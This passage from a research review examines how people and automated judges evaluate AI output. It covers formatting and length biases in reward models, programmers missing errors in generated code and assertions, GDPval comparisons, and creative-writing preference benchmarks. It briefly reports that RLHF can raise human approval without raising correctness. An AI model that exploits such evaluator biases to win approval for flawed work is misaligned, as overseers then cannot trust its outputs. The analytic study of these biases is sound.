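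Wu and Aji's experts were much better than the crowd at rejecting errors, but participants in this study who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than the rest at judging the model's answers. The difficulty of the material may explain the difference. An educated reader can reject a claim about drinking ten cups of coffee a day without medical training, but needs to know physics to judge an answer to a physics exam question. Self-ratings are also a poor measure of what people know.

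### Lists, bold text, links and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) focused on formatting rather than length. They first counted how often various features appeared in preferred and rejected answers, using about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval.

| Share of answers containing | People, preferred | People, rejected | GPT-4, preferred | GPT-4, rejected |
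|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

Like the Arena's length coefficient, these figures cannot show whether the formatting caused the votes or merely accompanied better answers. In Zhang and colleagues' data, people very slightly favour answers with emoji and links, although the paper concludes that only GPT-4 does.

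In a second, controlled test, they took answers that contained a feature, removed it without changing the rest of the text, and had automated judges and reward models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the feature, where 50% would mean no preference.

| Judge or reward model | Bold | Lists | Links | Emoji |
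|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 75 | 97.25 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 62 | 28 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored every feature, but the other models' preferences varied widely. FsfairX strongly favored bold text and strongly disliked emoji. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases but not formatting bias, favored lists more than FsfairX did. Scoring qualities separately does not remove every bias either. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately before combining them, much as Wu and Aji recommend, and it was nearly indifferent to lists and emoji, but it chose the version with bold text 98% of the time.

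A list can make an answer easier to read, so a judge that ignores formatting is not always better. One preference reported in the 2024 draft by Zhang and colleagues is harder to defend. When a user asked for five countries beginning with S, GPT-4 preferred a numbered list with a friendly opening line to a comma-separated list on one line, though both answers were correct.

A small amount of data was enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer containing the formatting feature they were testing. A reward model trained on these pairs chose the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added about 100 pairs (0.14% of the data) in which the answer with a list always won, the reward model chose lists 71.5% of the time. For bold text, about 500 added pairs (0.7%) raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.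 The original data had no examples of the feature left to contradict the new pairs. The same number of pairs might have less effect in a normal dataset, where formatted answers sometimes lose.

Deleting formatted answers from the training data works poorly. In a later experiment, this removed 57% of the training pairs, and the resulting reward model was worse at recognising good answers. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that produces two scores, which are trained to predict together which answer won. Training also pushes the first score to correlate with the amount of bold text and the number of list items, and the second not to. The first score captures the preference for formatting, and the second is meant to reflect quality. This lowered the win rate of answers with bold text from 89% to 50.5% and that of answers with lists from 92.5% to 53%. On RewardBench, which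 tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for chat and rose by more than four for reasoning.

### Whether newer automated judges are less biased

GPT-4 and Claude-1 date from 2023. Newer judges are clearly better in some ways, but the studies have conflicting results on length, and none shows that the biases have disappeared.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report the most favorable result in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs that people have already compared. For each judge, they measured the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship. They warn that this holds for a single set of instructions. They also did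 not change the length of any answer, so a dislike of padding and a liking for useful detail could cancel out in the correlation.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did change the length and got a different result. Five judges compared answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long but no better. A bias score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer, and −1 means it always chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. All five judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so the difference in results must come from the methods rather than the models.

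Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's study. When one answer used Markdown and the other had the same content in plain prose, four of the five judges strongly favored Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored +0.10. Two human annotators compared 30 of these pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The sample is small, but the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that automated judges favor formatting more than people do.

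The newest comparison is *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which gave the same tests to two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and to five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts for one older judge and 21 for the other, beyond the changes expected by chance. For the 2026 judges, it changed at most 6.

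GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five 2026 judges marked them down, often enough that padding the better answer could make it lose. Every judge had instructions to ignore length. Lukassen and colleagues point out that many tests pad only the worse answer, which makes this overreaction look like good judgment.

The 2026 judges reacted at least as much as the older ones to invented citations and emotional language. In the tests that padded an answer or rewrote it in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, their accuracy fell from 94–98% to 77–84%, while GPT-4o's fell from 99% to 87%. Accuracy here means choosing the clearer of two correct answers. An emotional rewrite may make an answer less clear, and distrusting an invented citation may be sensible. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same answers could show how much of the reaction to tone is bias.

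They also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. These models were good at detecting planted errors. When the researchers broke the reasoning in the better answer, the typical model lowered the probability it gave that answer by 0.83. But when they left the reasoning intact and rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

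## Programmers and other professionals judging generated work

Wu and Aji's educated judges caught many more planted errors than the crowd workers did, even though they weren't specialists in the questions' subjects, so expertise seems likely to protect readers from being misled by good prose. Programmers who judge code know the subject and can often run an answer to see whether it works, but they still miss many mistakes. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the writing.

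### ChatGPT answers and Stack Overflow answers

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They balanced the sample by popularity, age and type (conceptual, how-to or debugging). They spent about 216 hours comparing ChatGPT's answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answers and with documentation and tutorials.

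Errors appeared in 52% of the answers, and 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. Of the incorrect answers, 54% were based on a misunderstanding of the question. For example, someone whose web page did not show a file-upload button got advice about file paths. Factual errors appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers and faulty code in 28%, and some answers had more than one kind of error.

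GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so readers' reactions to its answers are more relevant today than these error rates. Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 people with programming experience, 11 of them students, and drew eight questions from the sample, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. For each question, participants read ChatGPT's answer and the human answer in the same font and layout, rated both, and chose the one they preferred. They could search the web and run code, but they could not look for the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each participant got through about five questions in 20 minutes.

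Participants preferred the human answer to ChatGPT's 65% of the time. They also rated the human answers as more correct, with an average score of 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's, so they were not simply fooled by ChatGPT's prose. But they failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time.

When participants did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. This is less bad than it sounds, because ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so people choosing at random would have preferred a wrong answer about 62.5% of the time. Still, a participant's preference for a ChatGPT answer was no sign that the answer was correct.

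In interviews afterwards, seven of the 12 said they had missed errors because ChatGPT's explanations seemed logical and insightful and its solutions were comprehensive and easy to read. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, although one could easily go undetected with only 12 participants. When asked about their preferences, ten participants mentioned correctness and six mentioned language. Four of those six liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured writing, and the other two preferred the casual tone of the human answers. One participant said of ChatGPT, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

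In a separate automated comparison of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers, ChatGPT's answers used 34% fewer words that express negative emotion and 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps". Kabir and colleagues also observed that the human answers more often included warnings about a solution's side effects.

The evidence that this style caused the missed errors is weaker. It comes mostly from participants' accounts of their own reasoning, and people are not always right about why they believed something. Comprehensive answers also differ from brief ones in content as well as style. Kabir and colleagues did not test whether participants would catch more errors if the same incorrect answers were rewritten in plainer prose. Their interviews do fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations make people more confident in an answer.

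### Judging generated assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a condition is true and stops the program with an error if it is not. In this example, the first line finds the largest number in a list and the second checks that the result came from the list.

```python
biggest = max(numbers)
assert biggest in numbers
```

This assertion is correct, because it never raises an error when the first line works correctly. But it is incomplete, because it would also pass if `biggest` were the smallest number in the list. The assertion `assert biggest > 0` would be incorrect, because it would raise an error for a list of negative numbers even though `max` had worked correctly.

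Some researchers hope assertions will make generated code easier to review, because a programmer could read one line about what a function should return instead of the whole function. This works only if programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, which Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*.

The study had 86 participants who could read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. It used 26 short functions from HumanEval, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each participant saw ten functions, each with its description and one assertion, and had to assume that the functions worked. They judged whether each assertion was correct and how completely it described the function's behavior, and said how confident they were.

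Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. About half of the assertions were correct, so their overall accuracy was roughly 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion computed the expected result from the first list without removing duplicates. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares this with [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. The pattern reversed for a function that matches parentheses, where 82%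 rejected the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognized the correct one.

Programming experience, skill in Python, experience with writing assertions and use of language models did not predict accuracy. Everyone in the study could program, so the results do not show whether programmers judge better than laypeople. They suggest, however, that a few more years of experience give programmers little protection against this kind of mistake.

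As a possible remedy, Kaufman and colleagues tried comments that explained the assertion in plain English. Before collecting the data, they had publicly registered their prediction that comments would help. Each assertion appeared either without a comment or with one of four kinds:

- An exact comment described the same condition as the assertion.
- An over-specified comment described a stricter condition, for example by adding a requirement that was not in the code.
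- An under-specified comment left out part of the condition, such as the requirement that the result contain no duplicates.
- An incorrect comment both added and left out requirements.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact, and they took time to read. Participants spent about 94 seconds on an assertion with no comment and 114 seconds on one with an exact comment.

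Under-specified comments may have done some harm. Participants were less accurate with them than with exact comments, and more confident than with no comment (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). The rise in confidence is better supported than the loss of accuracy, which is uncertain. If under-specified and exact comments were equally good, a difference in accuracy this large would still occur by chance about 4% of the time, and this was one of several comparisons.

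Kaufman and colleagues varied how accurately the comments described the assertion but not their tone, polish or clarity, so the study did not measure the effect of style. The closest it came was comparing assertions with and without comments, and having a comment made no clear difference to participants' accuracy. Without a comment, participants were right only 63% of the time. They were poor judges of assertions even with no explanation to persuade them, most likely because the logic is hard to follow.

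The assertions came from old models and concerned simple functions. Kaufman and colleagues expect their results to apply to newer models because they studied readers rather than models. That is reasonable if newer models' mistakes are about as easy to spot, but the study can't establish this.

A missed error can also affect later models if developers train on people's judgments. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can raise human approval without raising correctness.

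### Accuracy and presentation in professional work

Reports, spreadsheets and slide decks have no unit tests, so OpenAI asked professionals to compare them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and film editing. People with an average of 14 years of experience in these jobs wrote the tasks from their own work. In one task, a concierge at a golf club has to produce a branded PDF that explains how to handle reservations.

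For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for the appearance of its work, such as document formatting and slide layout. Patwardhan and colleagues said GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, by which they meant following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. In a later version of the paper, they credit GPT-5 with following instructions and no longer mention accuracy as its particular strength.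 They also had a model sort the graders' written reasons into categories. The table shows how often some common complaints appeared, as a share of all the work each model produced.

| Complaint | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Requested files missing | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Required content missing | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
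| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Claude and GPT-5 made factual errors at similar rates, but graders complained about GPT-5's formatting twice as often as Claude's. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that factual errors are relatively rare and that the models differ mainly in formatting and in how well they follow instructions.

These figures count graders' complaints, which may not match the actual faults. Graders can see broken formatting at a glance but may miss a wrong number in a spreadsheet, and the table leaves out any error they missed. The categories also leave most of the losses unexplained. Claude lost 52% of its comparisons, but all the complaints in the full list add up to only about 15% of its work.

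The results for different file types also suggest that presentation mattered. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons in which the work was plain text, and GPT-5 won 22%. With PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, Claude won between 45% and 48%. Claude may have gained from its layouts, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work.

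They also tried to improve GPT-5's work with new instructions to check it for correctness, look at an image of every page for layout problems, and avoid wordiness. Before the change, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and afterwards none did. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. Most of the instructions concerned formatting, so better presentation probably accounts for some of this gain, but the extra checks could also have removed errors of substance.

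Preferring good formatting can be a sound judgment rather than a bias. A client can't use a slide with half its text cut off, and the golf club's concierge had to produce a document that was "easy to follow, professionally branded". But a single vote gives the same weight to a clumsy layout and a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. In another 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The experts judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including about 3% in the catastrophic category, which covers work such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

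Models now do much better. In an updated summary, Patwardhan and colleagues put the top model's rate of wins and ties at about 74%, and OpenAI reported even higher scores when it announced GPT-5.5.

| Model | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI gave no GDPval result for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

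A grader can prefer a flawed report to a worse one, so these scores do not mean that 85% of GPT-5.5's work was free of errors. Epoch AI, a research organization, instead judged models by the standards it sets for its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. The following month, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch's tasks differ from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a model can often win comparisons with experts and still fall short of what a particular employer would accept.

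Another approach is to assess presentation separately. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, added a test called AA-Briefcase to its main index. Models work on long office projects with thousands of source files and are graded on task completion, quality of analysis and presentation. The halo effect could still make a polished report's analysis look better than it is, but the score for verifiable success should be less vulnerable.

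### Whether users question finished-looking work

GDPval's graders were paid to look for faults. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers everyday use, based on 9,830 conversations with Claude during one week in January 2026. An automated system checked each conversation for 11 behaviors that Anthropic considers signs of skilled use, such as stating a clear goal or questioning the model's reasoning.

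In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users gave more direction in these conversations. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they questioned the results less. They were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

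Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. This is plausible, but the study is observational and compares different people doing different tasks. Someone designing a button has fewer facts to check than someone asking about tax law. Users may also have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, and neither would appear in the conversation. Anthropic acknowledges these explanations. It also didn't measure how polished each artifact was, so the study can't show whether users questioned the better-looking ones less.

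### Checking the work instead of the writing

Professionals often have more to judge by than the prose. A programmer can run a function, an accountant can add up a column again, and a lawyer can look up a cited case. A leap-year function that returns True for 1900 is wrong, however well its comments are written.

All 12 participants in Kabir and colleagues' study ran some of the code they were judging, which may be one reason they usually preferred the human answers. They still missed errors, partly because they had only about two minutes for each answer. This often happened when checking an answer meant running it in a programming tool or reading long documentation. Running the code also does not reveal every problem. Only 2% of the errors in ChatGPT's code were syntax errors, which stop a program from starting, while 48% were logic errors. To find a logic error by running the code, someone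 has to try a suitable input and know what the result should be. The code may also work but solve a different problem because ChatGPT misunderstood the question.

Kaufman and colleagues had ten more programmers think aloud as they judged five assertions each. They got 11 of the 50 judgments wrong. They relied at least partly on intuition for 12 judgments and got seven of those wrong. For the other 38, they used only more systematic methods, such as tracing the logic or comparing the assertion with the function's description clause by clause, and got four wrong. This difference may arise partly because people fall back on intuition when a problem is hard.

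One systematic method was to look for an input that would make the assertion fail, as [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] do in the example of the two lists. Participants did this in 18 of the 29 cases in which they decided that an assertion was wrong, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected it was wrong and wanted to confirm it. If people mostly test what already looks doubtful, good writing could do harm by preventing doubt, even among people able to run a test. Neither study of programmers tested this.

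Careful checking is also slow. In the larger experiment, participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate what checking costs on GDPval's tasks. Human experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

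model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

where *w* is the chance that the model's work is good enough, which Patwardhan and colleagues estimate from its win rate. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the expert, but after checking and repairs the expert finished only 1.12 times as fast.

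With a better model, reviewing takes up a larger share of the expert's time. If *w* were 85% and the other times stayed the same, the total would fall to about 174 minutes, and the review would take more than 60% of it. The expert could then save far more time by skimming than by waiting for a still better model, and the work would look fine most of the time.

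## Readers judging prose when correctness is held equal

No test can show whether a poem is good. Two letters of condolence can both be grammatical and get every name right, yet one can be far better. Researchers compare texts that have no obvious errors to find out what people prefer and whether they agree.

### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test of how well automated systems predict human judgments of creative writing. Most of the researchers were from ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, and the open-source research community M-A-P. The test has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Human annotators rated one text in each pair above the other, and the system has to pick the same one.

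Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, such as science fiction, eulogies and product reviews, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, which now serves as a cupboard. Twenty language models answered each prompt five times. An automated filter then discarded the answers that had serious grammatical errors or factual inconsistencies, or that clearly ignored the prompt, which were about 15% of the total.

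Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining answers from 0 to 3 rather than choosing directly between two texts. A 3 meant creative and good enough to publish, a 2 competent but predictable, a 1 formulaic, and a 0 unusable. Two texts became a pair if at least two of three annotators ranked them in the same order, their scores differed by at least one point, and a check found no confounding factor such as a large difference in length.

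The matching was looser than this suggests. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Some very long texts account for much of that gap, but the medians also differ, at 962 and 792 words. Correctness is not quite equal either. The scoring criteria included following the prompt, using correct grammar and, in non-fiction, getting the facts right. A score of 1 could mean that the answer was in the wrong language, and 1 was the median score of the rejected Chinese texts. Some pairs therefore probably contain one good text and one faulty one.

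Ying and colleagues tested four standard reward models, which return only a score, and three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. They also tested 14 general-purpose language models as zero-shot judges, with instructions but no training for the task. On average, the standard reward models agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time and the zero-shot judges did so 53.9% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. The best generative reward model reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

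The averages conceal large differences between models and genres. This table gives some of the results for English, as percentages.

| Model | Type | Functional documents | Fiction | Poetry | Scripts | All genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 65.2 | 62.9 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 62.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.6 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 53.1 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 79.3 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 85.9 | 81.8 |
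| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 64.8 | 57.4 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 70.3 | 65.7 | 80.0 | 34.8 | 65.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Judge | 55.4 | 46.7 | 72.0 | 21.7 | 48.1 |

On Chinese poetry, one standard reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. Ying and colleagues take such swings as a sign that the models have memorized brittle rules for each genre. But 18.2% is two out of 11 and 81.8% is nine out of 11, and nearly all the other scores for Chinese poetry are also whole elevenths, so the test seems to contain only about 11 pairs of Chinese poems. By the same reasoning, it has about 23 pairs of English scripts. Guessing can produce wide swings on so few pairs. The low scores on English scripts are harder to explain by guessing, because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50%. But all the judges saw the same pairs, so a few unusual scripts could have lowered all their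 scores.

### Whether reward models mostly learn to detect errors

Ying and colleagues conclude that current RLHF methods mainly teach reward models to detect objective errors. They note that reward models score 95% on the parts of RewardBench that involve errors such as safety violations and factual mistakes, but do little better than chance when such errors are absent.

The average of 52.7% is weak support for this. It comes from only four models, one of which, AceMath, was designed for mathematics. AceMath also has the same English average as Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model from another developer, and the same English score in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Of the other two models, RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English and the other scored 53.1%. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between about 47% and 53% 95% of the time, so RM-Mistral-7B had clearly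 learned something about the annotators' taste.

The two benchmarks also differ in much more than the presence of errors. A direct test would add errors to some of the WritingPreferenceBench texts and measure how much better the same models did, but Ying and colleagues did not run one. Reward models learn some preferences unrelated to errors, such as the one for bold text that Zhang and colleagues measured. A low score on WritingPreferenceBench may mean that a model's preferences differ from the annotators'. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators only 42% of the time in Chinese. Guessing is unlikely to produce a score that far below 50%, so o3's preferences must often have been the opposite of theirs.

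The type of training data may matter more than the type of model. *UniCreative* (2026) reports that on another creative-writing benchmark, the best score-only reward models reached about 78%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73.1% and just behind a generative reward model at 80.7%. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which trained score-only and generative models both beat zero-shot judges at assessing creative writing. So a score-only model can learn literary preferences, presumably if its training includes enough judgments of literary texts.

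The 81.8% score isn't enough to show that reasoning is the remedy, because it comes from one model in one language. The other two generative reward models also reason before they choose, and they scored between 50% and 63%. One of them is the same size as the top-scoring model but scored 25 percentage points lower in English. Among the zero-shot judges, reasoning ability was almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

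WritingPreferenceBench can't show how much people agree about writing, because it excludes pairs on which annotators disagreed too much and reports no figure for annotator agreement.

### Trained writers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) collected judgments of the same texts from two kinds of reader. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing and asked them to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. To write each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the author's style, and an outline of the passage's content.

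GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024, received the same instructions. In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time. They cut each book into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained the model to turn the description back into the author's text. They did this for 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

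The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers from the United States and Britain then judged pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model. No writer judged their own work, and nobody told the judges which excerpt was which. In some comparisons they chose the better-written excerpt, and in others they saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to its style.

The table shows how often each group chose the model's excerpt and how well its members agreed with one another. The last two columns give a version of kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance.

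| Question and model | Writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI | Writers' agreement | General readers' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Closer in style, prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Closer in style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which sound more dramatic than percentages. They divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. If readers choose the AI text 58% of the time, its odds are 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, and the odds ratio is about 1.9, close to the paper's figure of 1.87. The table's percentages for prompted models come from reversing this calculation.

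The writers strongly disfavored text from prompted models, while general readers slightly preferred it. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, the writers in 58% of pairs and general readers in 70%. The writers' preference was close to an even split, but their kappa of 0.67 means that two of them would pick the same excerpt in roughly 84% of pairs. They thought the model was clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. Two general readers would agree only about 63% of the time, barely more than if each had picked the AI text in a random 70% of pairs.

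The two groups also gave different reasons for their preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analyzed the written explanations from this experiment. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well, seemed organized or was easy to follow. The writers quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the tone felt justified. David Foster Wallace is famous for long sentences, but one lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of him were "unbearably long".

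This difference has appeared in more than one study. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) modeled the preferences of 101 critics, students and lay readers across five collections of stories, and found two main groups. One, mostly non-experts, prioritized readability and richness of language. The other, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its themes, the variety of its rhetoric and how its emotions change. Marco and colleagues argue that this explains why some studies find AI fiction better than human fiction and others find it worse.

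Clichés seem to have put the writers off prompted models. Pangram, an AI-detection program, flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted texts, the writers were less likely to choose those with higher detection scores, but general readers were not. Cliché density accounted for only about 16% of that relationship, so most of it remains unexplained.

High agreement among the writers doesn't prove they were right. They had studied in similar programs, where they may have learned the same criteria, and they had written all the human excerpts themselves. A 450-word passage is also too short to show whether a writer can sustain a plot.

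### Blind tests with newer models

In March 2026, The New York Times published a quiz with five pairs of short passages, each pairing human writing with AI writing. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text. The quiz had far more readers than any experiment, but its design was weak. mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?* that Claude chose the human passages and wrote the AI versions, and that not all the human passages are especially good. FlowingData (2026) adds that such short passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favor human writers for now.

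*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by using translated novels. It took the openings of 15 acclaimed recent novels in French, Polish and Japanese, with each opening about 8,000 words long in English. Each novel already had a published English translation by a professional. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were used to produce a second version of each opening, translating it in sections, then reviewing and revising the results. Both versions tell the same story, so preferences between them depend mostly on wording, though a translation can also contain mistakes.

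Fifteen avid readers each judged two of the books, and every book had two readers. They read one complete version and then the other, and said which they would rather continue. The researchers balanced the order of the versions. At least a day later, the readers compared the same two texts side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and bad phrases, and chose again.

| | Whole opening | Short passages |
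|---|---|---|
| Choices for the human translation | 19 of 30 (63%) | 522 of 772 (68%) |
| Same choice by both readers of a book | 6 of 15 (40%) | 64% |

The preference for the human translation is statistically clear only for the short passages. A similar share of readers preferred it after 30 pages, but the two readers of each book chose the same version for fewer than half of the 15 books. With so few books, this could be chance, but it also fits the ratings. Readers agreed fairly well on whether a human translation was smooth and hardly at all on whether a machine translation was immersive. Ferstler and colleagues suggest that readers recognize the same weak phrases but differ in how well an uneven text still works for them as literature.

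The machine translations were uneven. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the machine's passages, compared with 12% of the human translator's. Results also varied widely between books. Readers preferred the machine's version in only 4% of the passages from one novel, but in 88% of those from *Hooked*, where both readers favored it. The original language made almost no difference.

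After reading both versions, participants correctly identified the machine translation in 17 of 30 comparisons. In 28 of the 30, they believed the version they preferred was the human one. Their preference may have influenced their guess about authorship, or the reverse. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes an experiment in which readers often rated AI stories above human ones until they learned who had written them, which suggests that beliefs about authorship can affect ratings.

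Automated scores gave the opposite result from the readers. All the methods that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including one using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, rated the machine translations higher on average. Their scores had a weak or negative correlation with people's choices, even for passages on which both readers agreed, so readers' differing tastes can't be the whole explanation. *StoryAlign* (2026) found a similar weakness in an automated method for scoring stories, which picked the better story 94% of the time when models had written both, but only 54% when a person had written one. A judge that reliably ranks models against each other may therefore be little better than chance at comparing them with human writers.

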